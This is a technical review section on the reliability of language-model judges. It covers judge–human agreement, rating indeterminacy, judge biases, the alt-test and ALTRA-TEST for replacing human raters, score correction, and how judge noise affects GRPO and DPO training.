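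In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people decided whether a model's response violated a rule about harmful conduct towards users. The judge agreed with them slightly less often than they agreed with each other, but the figure for agreement between people comes from only 90 comparisons, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

| Task | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, ties left out (MT-Bench, 2023) | 81% | 85% |
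| Definite answers (*RouterWorld*) | 95.0%, kappa 0.89 | 92.0%, kappa 0.84 (majority label) |
| Support for citations (*FACTUM*) | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.68 |
| Unmet instructions (*IF-RewardBench*) | F1 0.744 | F1 0.681 |
| HealthBench criteria (*MeditronFO*) | macro F1 0.672 | macro F1 0.698 |
| Japanese medical criteria (Hisada and colleagues) | balanced F1 0.756 | balanced F1 0.795–0.851 (settled label) |
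| Safety violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

In three rows of the table, the judge's figure is higher than the human one, but a judge can get a higher figure without being better than people. Suppose two physicians are each right about 86 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 76 percent of the time, as often as the physicians in the Japanese study agreed. A judge that was also right 86 percent of the time would match the correct labels ten percentage points more often than the physicians matched each other, although it was only as accurate as either of them.

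He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, removed this advantage by comparing the judge with the median rating of a group of people, and each person with the median of the others. On one task, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Their alpha with each other was only 0.23, so Mistral Large, with an alpha of 0.28 against the median, seemed to do better. But a single student compared with the median of the other eight reached 0.40. The alternative annotator test formalizes this kind of comparison.

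Across three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. Newer models did not close the gap. When judging whether a summary of Java code covers what the code does, people scored 0.84, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.49 to 0.59. The newer models were tested with the original prompts and might do better with prompts written for them.

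Judges look especially good on the answers that people dispute most, but this too can be an illusion, because selecting answers on which people disagree necessarily lowers the human baseline. On 68 summaries of Python code that received three different ratings from three people, GPT-4-turbo reached an alpha of 0.41 with the median rating, against a human baseline of −0.02. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place. They set one rater aside, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and compared the absent rater with those two. This person also appeared to beat the human baseline, by 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

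So a judge can exceed the human-human figure without being better than a person. Whether it should exceed that figure depends on why people disagree. Some disagreement comes from error, as when a physician overlooks a sentence or misreads a criterion. A better judge would avoid these mistakes and match the correct label more often than any one physician does. But some disagreement is a legitimate difference of opinion, for example over how cautious medical advice should be, and a judge that always sides with the majority in such cases isn't more accurate than the minority.

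The data rarely show whether a disagreement comes from a slip or a difference of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians are explain 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depends on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. That suggests developers could reduce some of the disagreement by writing clearer test cases, though missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Researchers would have to ask the same physicians again to tell slips from opinions, since a slip, unlike an opinion, should often disappear the second time.

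### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single rater may also think two different ratings are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions are vague or the text lacks context. For instance, an insult between friends may be toxic or harmless, depending on how it is read.

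Most studies make raters choose one label even when more than one is reasonable. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 50 consider it clearly harmless and 30 find both labels reasonable. If those 30 split evenly, "harmless" wins by 65 to 35. But half of the raters thought "toxic" was a reasonable label. A moderator who wants to remove anything that might reasonably count as toxic needs that number, and the majority label doesn't include it. The label also looks the same as one on which all 100 raters agreed.

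Guerdan and colleagues prove that the lost information can't be recovered from the forced choices alone. A result of 35 to 65 could equally come from 35 raters who see only toxicity and 65 who see only harmlessness. They therefore propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every label that rater considers reasonable, and comparing the judge with the share of raters who accept each label.

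This matters when choosing a judge, because models and people may answer differently when they are equally unsure. If unsure people tend to answer "harmless" and an equally unsure judge tends to answer "toxic", the two will disagree often even though they see the comment the same way. In tests on 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh when they used forced choices.

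These results show what could happen, because the researchers simulated people's response sets rather than collecting them. They varied how often a rater who had chosen one label would also have accepted the other. The same probability, estimated from the models' own answers, varied widely. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it. In the simulations, developers who already had forced-choice labels could get most of the benefit by collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items. Where neither is possible, comparing the full distribution of ratings works better than comparing majority labels. These methods don't show whether a particular disagreement is legitimate. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) notes that variation in ratings can reflect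 either meaningful differences or error.

### Errors that point in one direction

Legitimate disagreement makes judges look worse than they are. Systematic errors are more dangerous in training because they repeatedly reward the same fault.

One is sensitivity to the order of the answers. *JudgePanel* reports that a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters gave the same verdict in both orders on 92 percent of RewardBench pairs, but on only 72 percent of JudgeBench pairs. It was right in both orders on 53 percent of the JudgeBench pairs and wrong in both on 19 percent. On the other 28 percent, its verdict depended on the order. The effect is larger where the answers are harder to tell apart. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids this effect.

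Length and style are harder to correct for, since a longer or better organized answer is sometimes better. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias on MT-Bench by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 9 percent. Stronger models are less affected by such crude padding, but subtler cues can still sway them, as the "Under 100 Characters" heading did with o3-mini.

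Judges may also favor answers from related models. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25 percent higher. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias. Part of such a gap could come from mistakes that the judge and the related model share. A model that has learned a false claim is likely both to write it in answers and to mark it correct when judging.

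The best-measured error in recent work is leniency. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked whether outputs were valid. They unanimously recognized about 58 percent of the valid outputs but unanimously caught only 2 percent of the invalid ones. All 14 missed another 26 percent of the invalid outputs, so no vote among them could have caught those. Judges also differ in how lenient they are. When Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same answers against full checklists, GPT-4o judged 80 percent of the criteria met, and GPT-5.1 judged 55 percent met. When the models graded one criterion at a time, with explanations, the range narrowed to 62 to 74 percent.

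Raising every answer's score by the same amount would not affect GRPO, but this kind of leniency mostly raises the scores of bad answers, since good ones pass anyway. It increases the false positive rate and lowers Youden's J, so the policy gets a weaker signal about which answers to avoid.

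## How can one test whether a judge may replace human raters?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a judge may replace human raters. An agreement figure doesn't settle this, because no level is accepted as high enough. The test uses the fair comparison described above, in which the judge and a person are both compared with the same other people. A judge passes if it represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does.

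### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three people who have labeled the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches, and the share whose label the absent annotator matches. For ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
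2. Find the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin, epsilon, from the annotator's share, because the judge is cheaper.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
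5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators the judge beats, and the judge passes at 0.5 or more.

Suppose that, over 100 answers, the judge does better than the absent annotator on 14, worse on 16 and equally well on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.84 and the annotator's is 0.86. An epsilon of 0.1 reduces the annotator's share to 0.76. The judge is 0.08 above that, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). An epsilon of 0.2 reduces the annotator's share to 0.66. The judge is then 0.18 above it, which is highly significant, so the judge "beats" this annotator despite doing slightly worse.

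Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on epsilon. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and their labels are more reliable. In their data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when epsilon was below 0.05.

The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, which ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. The models were two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, plus small Llama and Mistral models. With plain prompts, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. All six could identify the star rating of a restaurant review, but none passed on MT-Bench. None passed on summary quality either, but two did once the researchers added four labeled examples to the prompt.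 Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin images, every model tested passed for color but struggled with shape.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used the test in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They removed concepts such as Harry Potter from language models and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the models' answers to questions were still correct. Three graduate students labeled the answers to 120 questions. The researchers set epsilon to 0.1, stricter than the value suggested for students, because the task needed little expertise. Gemini passed with a winning rate of 0.67, which means it beat two of the three students. The paper reports a single p-value of 0.027, although the test produces one for each annotator.

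A judge can pass the basic test without telling good answers from bad. Suppose 90 percent of the answers are good and three annotators each mislabel 10 percent, independently of each other. A judge that rates every answer good then does better than the absent annotator on 7.4 percent of answers and worse on 7.4 percent. With 100 answers and an epsilon of 0.2, it would almost certainly pass. Something similar happened when the Mistral model rated the factual consistency of summaries, to which people gave the top score 89 percent of the time. The model passed because it also gave mostly top scores, although overall its ratings of the summaries barely correlated with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which is the better choice when labels are lopsided.

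### Testing without shared annotators

The alt-test requires the same people to label every answer, but on many projects each person labels only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per answer, and it doesn't matter who gave them. A program draws a random sample of the answers, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per answer with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. The replacement is acceptable if:

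alpha with the judge − alpha without the judge + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without the judge) > 0

The test allows the judge to increase disagreement by up to 10 percent. The program repeats the draw several hundred times, and the judge passes if it stays within this limit in at least 95 percent of the draws.

Alpha corrects for chance, so Judge A fails this test. In the example above, replacing one of the three human labels with Judge A's lowers alpha from 0.39 to 0.15, but the margin allows a drop of only 0.06.

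In simulations with known correct labels, 88 percent of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators passed with 100 answers, and 98 percent passed with 200. Fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate judges passed. Using real data, Omar and colleagues took judges that passed with 300 answers and looked for the smallest number with which each would still have passed. The median was 111. They therefore advise that about 100 answers are often enough.

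Newer models passed only in some cases. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When each judge could use its best prompt for each dataset, 95 passed, but allowing up to five attempts makes a lucky pass more likely. The task mattered more than the model. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of three human labels with the best judge's label lowered alpha to 0.61.

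One image dataset had independently known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass is weak evidence if people hardly agree with each other. The margin grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a judge that guessed at random started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test. An overall pass can also hide disagreement with one group. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Tests of this kind cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human annotators, because those mistakes count as agreement.

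### How many human labels a claim needs

A hundred answers may be enough to compare a judge with people, but they are too few to show that the judge almost never makes a certain mistake. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 3 ÷ n. A judge that makes no errors in 100 checks could therefore still have an error rate of about 3 percent.

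| Checks without an error | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | up to 5.8% |
| 100 | up to 3.0% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% |

Only bad answers count when testing a claim about a judge's false positive rate. To show that a judge passes no more than 3 percent of bad answers, a developer needs about 100 bad answers, and the judge must reject all of them. If 90 percent of the policy's answers are good, the developer must label about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 bad ones.

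Usami and colleagues build such limits into two tests. The null test is the earlier check with two copies of the same answer. To pass, a judge must prefer one copy to the other less than 5 percent of the time, even after allowing for chance. In the utility test, the judge sees a better and a worse answer and must pick the better one at least 75 percent of the time, with the same allowance.

A judge can pass either test and fail the other. With a neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b picked the better answer 89 percent of the time, but it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 pairs (2 percent). A true rate of 6 percent is still plausible, so it failed the null test. With a strict prompt, Qwen3.6-35B never preferred one of two identical answers. It picked the better answer 79 percent of the time, but the lower limit of that estimate was 74.5 percent, so it narrowly missed the utility threshold.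 Benchmark labels, not human raters, determined which answer was better.

Usami and colleagues also require a judge to give at least 99 percent of its verdicts in the required format. Mistral's model Devstral Small 2 failed this check because it wrapped 211 of 612 verdicts in extra formatting. The check doesn't measure the model's judgment, but format matters in a training run because a program has to read every verdict.

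### Correcting a judge's average score

Developers may use a judge's pass rate to estimate what share of a policy's answers is good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with people on 90 percent of answers and still overstate or understate this share by 10 percentage points. If it overstates one policy's share and understates another's, it can rank the two in the wrong order even when their true shares are almost 20 points apart.

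A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by solving the earlier formula for the pass rate for x, the share of good answers:

x = (pass rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges, with error rates estimated from a set of human-labeled answers. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.6, and passes 75 percent of a policy's answers. The true share of good answers is then (0.75 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 − 0.6), or 50 percent.

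The correction divides by Youden's J, as the derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also shows, so a small J magnifies every measurement error. In this example J is 0.3. If the false positive rate is really 0.65 instead of 0.6, the true share is 40 percent, and if it is 0.55, the true share is 57 percent. For a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the same errors would move an estimate of 50 percent only to 47 or 53 percent. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1 ÷ J². At a J of 0 the formula fails, because the judge passes the same share of answers however good they are.

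The same paper warns against using one set of judge error rates for two policies. Suppose a second policy also writes 50 percent good answers, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge passes 65 percent of them. The judge then passes 77.5 percent of its answers overall. If the developer corrects that figure with the first policy's error rates, the estimated share of good answers is 58 percent, and the second policy appears to be 8 points better although the two are equally good.

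### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one on a small labeled sample, then applies the difference to a large unlabeled set:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabeled answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labeled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 75 percent of 10,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 other answers, chosen at random, people pass 50 percent and the judge passes 75 percent. The estimate of the human pass rate is then 75 + (50 − 75), or 50 percent. This estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labeled answers are a random sample from the policy being measured.

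The estimate is right on average but can still be imprecise. For the judge with a J of 0.3, this simple version is a little less precise than averaging the 200 human labels alone. An improved version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the human labels. With the best weight, it is never less precise than that average.

### How many human labels a judge can save

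Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much any such method can help. It applies to methods that are right on average and that combine a random sample of human labels with any number of pass-or-fail verdicts. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge can then make each human label worth at most this many labels:

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

r² is provably at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least 50 percent of the time, but no more often than the policy gives good answers. The judge therefore can't replace more than half of the human labels, even if it grades millions of answers.

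A short argument shows why, for a judge with a positive J. The squared correlation can be written as a product:

r² = J × (share of failed answers that are bad − share of passed answers that are bad)

The judge agrees with people when it passes a good answer or fails a bad one. The policy's share of good answers includes those the judge passes and those it fails. Both agreement and this share count the good answers that the judge passes, so if agreement is no higher than the share, the judge fails at least as many good answers as bad ones. At most half of the answers it fails are then bad, so the bracket is at most 0.5. Since J is at most 1, r² is also at most 0.5.

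Judge B from the earlier example is on this boundary, since it agrees with people on 90 percent of answers and 90 percent of the answers are good. It rejects 90 good answers and 90 bad ones. Its J is 0.8 and its r² is 0.39, so adding its verdicts makes each human label worth at most 1.64 labels. The judge with a J of 0.3 helps much less. When half of the answers are good, its r² is 0.12, so 200 human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from this judge are worth about 227 human labels.

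The condition covers the common case where the judge is no better at a task than the model it grades. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, the judge's agreement with the correct label equals its own accuracy. Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MMLU, whose labels are correct answers rather than human opinions, the saving was often well below two. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped somewhat, but did not raise the saving above the limit for the strongest models.

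The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the possible saving rises to a factor of four. The proof also doesn't cover methods that accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the policy's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, using human-labeled answers to rule out implausible error rates. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with similar methods. A version that handles confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30 percent. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they are still far too small to make human labels unnecessary.

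### Why a certified judge may still train badly

These tests certify labels, or an average of labels, on a fixed set of answers, but training uses the labels differently. For example, the formula that corrects the average score does not help GRPO. If a developer applied it to each reward, by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J, GRPO would cancel both steps when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as long as J is positive. The advantages would not change, even for answers that the judge got wrong.

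The replacement tests also pool answers to different prompts, so, as with a correlation across prompts, a judge can do well without telling apart the answers to any one prompt. A better test set for a training judge would contain several answers to each prompt, so that the developer could compare them.

A judge can also pass both tests and still make more harmful mistakes than a person. If an annotator makes random slips on 5 percent of the answers and a judge wrongly passes a different 5 percent, all containing invented references, the two could score about equally on both tests. But the policy could learn to write more invented references, which would raise the judge's error rate above the 5 percent the developer measured.

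## What does theory say about the break-even point?

In theory, a judge breaks even when it passes good and bad answers equally often, so its Youden's J is zero. Rad and colleagues derived this result for GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. A judge with a J above zero should improve the policy, and one with a J below zero should make it worse. This is a very low bar because a judge with a J of 0.1 is barely better than a coin toss. But the result depends on assumptions that don't hold for many real judges.

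In this theory, "good" means truly good, so J measures agreement with the truth. A developer can only estimate that agreement, using human raters, a reference judge or an answer key.

### Why the boundary is at zero

Let p be the share of bad answers among those the policy gives to a prompt. The earlier formula for the judge's pass rate then becomes:

pass rate = true positive rate × (1 − p) + false positive rate × p

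Every reward is 0 or 1, so the pass rate also determines the standard deviation of the rewards, σ:

σ = √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate))

GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which is the pass rate, and divides by σ. Good answers earn the true positive rate on average and bad answers earn the false positive rate, so their average advantages are:

good answers: (true positive rate − pass rate) ÷ σ = J × p ÷ σ

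bad answers: (false positive rate − pass rate) ÷ σ = −J × (1 − p) ÷ σ

The gap between them is J ÷ σ. Since σ is positive, whether training favors good or bad answers depends only on the sign of J.

If half the answers are bad, the judge from the previous section with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.6 has a pass rate of 0.75. Its σ is 0.433 and its J is 0.3, so the gap is about 0.69. A perfect judge would have a σ of 0.5 and a gap of 2. The weaker judge's feedback still moves the policy in the right direction, but only about a third as strongly.

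Training on a judge's verdicts can make a policy worse even when most of the verdicts are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge passes 54 of these and 4 of the 100 good ones. Its false positive rate is 0.06 and its true positive rate is 0.04, so J is −0.02. The judge is still right about 850 answers, or 85 percent, because it fails nearly all answers and 90 percent of them are bad. But good answers make up 10 percent of the whole set and only 7 percent of the answers that pass, so training on these verdicts makes the policy worse. It would get worse slowly, because the gap is only −0.09.

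### How fast the policy changes

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into an equation of motion for the share of bad answers:

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, the step size that the developer chooses, and J ÷ σ is the gap. The product p × (1 − p) enters twice. The first time is because training compares good answers with bad ones, and a sample rarely contains both if either kind is rare. The second is because the policy turns internal scores into probabilities, and a small change in a score moves a probability of 50 percent much further than one close to 0 or 100 percent.

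If J is above zero, p shrinks towards 0. If J is zero, p stays the same on average, and if J is below zero, p grows towards 1. When there are several ways to be right or wrong, the equation gains another positive factor, which changes how fast p moves but not its direction. This factor depends on how strongly the policy favors a few of those ways.

Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which they call "rate, not fate." They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but this is only a rule of thumb because σ also depends on the judge's errors. Solving the equation for the judge with a J of 0.3 shows that it needs about 3 times as long as a perfect judge to reduce bad answers from 50 to 10 percent, and almost 6 times as long to reduce them from 50 to 1 percent.

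The delay grows because the judge's random errors make the last bad answers harder to distinguish from good ones. When few bad answers remain, a perfect judge gives nearly every answer a reward of 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is tiny and GRPO gives the rare failure a very large negative advantage. A judge that also fails 10 percent of the good answers keeps σ at about 0.3, so each bad answer gets a smaller penalty, and most of the answers the judge fails are good.

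### The test on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers then randomly flipped some of the verdicts. J therefore measures agreement with the unit tests, not with people. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt.

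| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But these results leave a wide interval between 0 and 0.3, where a weak judge might help too little to be worth using. They also don't confirm that noise leaves the final result unchanged. No noisy run reached the clean run's accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say that two passes through the data are too few to determine where the runs would end up.

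The collapse at a J of −0.1 was larger than the theory suggests, since such a small negative J should degrade the policy slowly. One possible reason is that a failing policy writes longer answers. The training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which may have added false negatives and lowered J further.

Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the strict one, which passed no bad answers but failed 70 percent of the good ones, did better than the lenient one, which passed every good answer and 70 percent of the bad ones. The gap in J ÷ σ at the start of training explains this better than how fast errors disappear late in training, which Rad and colleagues connect it to. Their formulas for the late stage favor the lenient judge. At the start, about 87 percent of answers are bad, and J ÷ σ is 1.55 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one. When good answers are this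 rare, every answer the strict judge passes is still good, while most of those the lenient judge passes are bad. The lenient judge gains the advantage once fewer than half of the answers are bad.

### Flipped preference labels

Preference labels follow the same logic. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e. Correct and wrong labels push the policy equally far in opposite directions, so the average push is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, times that of clean labels. It falls to zero at a noise rate of 50 percent, which is the break-even point.

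The cost in labels rises faster than the signal falls. The random error in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n. If the signal is only 0.4 times as strong, the random error must also be 0.4 times as large to give an equally clear result, and that takes 1 ÷ 0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive this multiplier for a version of DPO:

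labels needed = labels needed without noise ÷ (1 − 2e)²

| Noise rate | Strength of the signal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The noise rate here is the share of wrong labels, not the rate at which two labelers disagree. The lowest disagreement rate between people on MT-Bench is 19 percent. This corresponds to a noise rate of about 11 percent, which implies that 1.6 times as many labels are needed. Using 19 percent as the noise rate would incorrectly give 2.6 times as many.

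At the prices Lambert reports, even a noise rate of 40 percent looks acceptable, because 25 labels from a strong AI model still cost less than one human label. The saving is smaller in practice because the extra labels require extra pairs of answers and more training. The saving also depends on the errors being random. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, a model trained on more of its labels only learns that preference more precisely.

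The multiplier comes from a theoretical guarantee rather than a measurement. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a simplified policy, a known noise rate and starting data that cover the relevant kinds of answers. They use a corrected form of DPO that compensates for the expected share of flipped labels. When they flipped 40 percent of the labels in a movie-review task, the corrected version scored 0.99 on a sentiment classifier without any extra data, as high as with clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88.

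### Rubrics with unequal errors

With rubrics, even random errors can change what the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write the average reward from a noisy pass-or-fail judge as the false positive rate plus J times the correct reward, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The same formula applies to each criterion of a rubric. GRPO subtracts the constant false positive term, so a criterion worth w points acts as if it were worth J × w. If J differs between criteria, their relative weights change.

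In the earlier rubric for chest pain, suppose the judge has a J of 0.3 on urging emergency care (5 points) and 0.9 on asking how long the pain has lasted (3 points). The two criteria then count as 1.5 and 2.7 points, so the policy gains more from asking the question than from urging emergency care. This can happen even when J is positive on every criterion, so a developer needs to measure J for each criterion, not only for the whole rubric.

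### How real judges compare with the boundary

Most judges have a J far above zero on ordinary answers. The table gives J for five cases from the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

| Judge and task | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, mathematics | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
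| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 93.2% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 95.6% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

The mathematics rows measure errors against correct answers, and the rubric rows measure them against a panel of leading models, not against people. If the theory's assumptions held, all five judges would improve a policy, and the main question would be how much extra training each requires. When training on such a judge fails, one of those assumptions probably did not hold.

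### Unlimited training

Noise leaves the final result unchanged only if training continues long enough and nothing limits how far the policy can move. Many training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiment, but their analysis shows that with a penalty, the policy settles where the push from the judge's feedback balances the pull towards the starting model.

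El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this balance lies at a lower accuracy when the judge is noisy, although still above that of the starting model. Their formula implies that the policy settles where:

log-odds of a good answer = log-odds at the start + J ÷ (β × σ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of good to bad answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. With a deliberately strong penalty of 2, a policy that starts with 50 percent good answers settles at about 76 percent with a perfect judge, but at 59 percent with the judge whose J is 0.3. Longer training doesn't close this gap. A weaker penalty would, but it would also let the policy move further from the starting model.

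### Some good answers at the start

If the policy never gives a good answer to a prompt, p is 1 and stays at 1 under the equation, whatever the judge's quality, because training has no good answers to reinforce. Training can make a good answer common if the policy already gives it occasionally.

A lenient judge slows training most on prompts that are nearly impossible. With a perfect judge, the model improves about 130 times more slowly on a prompt with 99 percent bad answers than on one with 50 percent. With the judge that has a J of 0.3, it improves about 720 times more slowly. Out of 1,000 answers to the hard prompt, that judge passes 9 of the 10 good ones, but also 594 of the 990 bad ones. The developer can avoid some of this slowdown by choosing easier prompts first, since the equation predicts the fastest progress when good and bad answers are about equally common.

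### Constant error rates

The equation still holds if the judge's error rates change, as long as J is the current value. But a J that the developer measured before training may no longer apply. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that, working without a reference answer, caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. If its true positive rate were 0.9 for both, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

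This comparison used different models, not successive stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi treat the same decline as a hypothesis for judges that compare answers with an answer key. A key should help, because the judge can reject a wrong final answer however persuasive the reasoning is. But these judges may also reject more good answers as a stronger policy writes them in more varied forms.

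### Errors that don't depend on the answer

The theory assumes one pass rate for all good answers and another for all bad ones, but real errors often cluster on particular prompts. Suppose a judge is always right on 80 percent of the prompts and always wrong on the other 20 percent. Its overall J is 0.6. If the errors were random, the policy would eventually learn to answer every prompt well. Here, J is 1 on most prompts and −1 on the rest, so training improves the answers to most prompts and makes the others worse. Mistakes in an answer key can have this effect because they are the same every time the prompt comes up.

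Xin (2026) measured such clustering in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The errors of rule-based checkers had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, eight answers with this correlation are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, so averaging over the group removes much less of the error than the group's size suggests. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and about zero for answers with units written out. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard each prompt is, which Xin did not separate from the effect of the answer's form.

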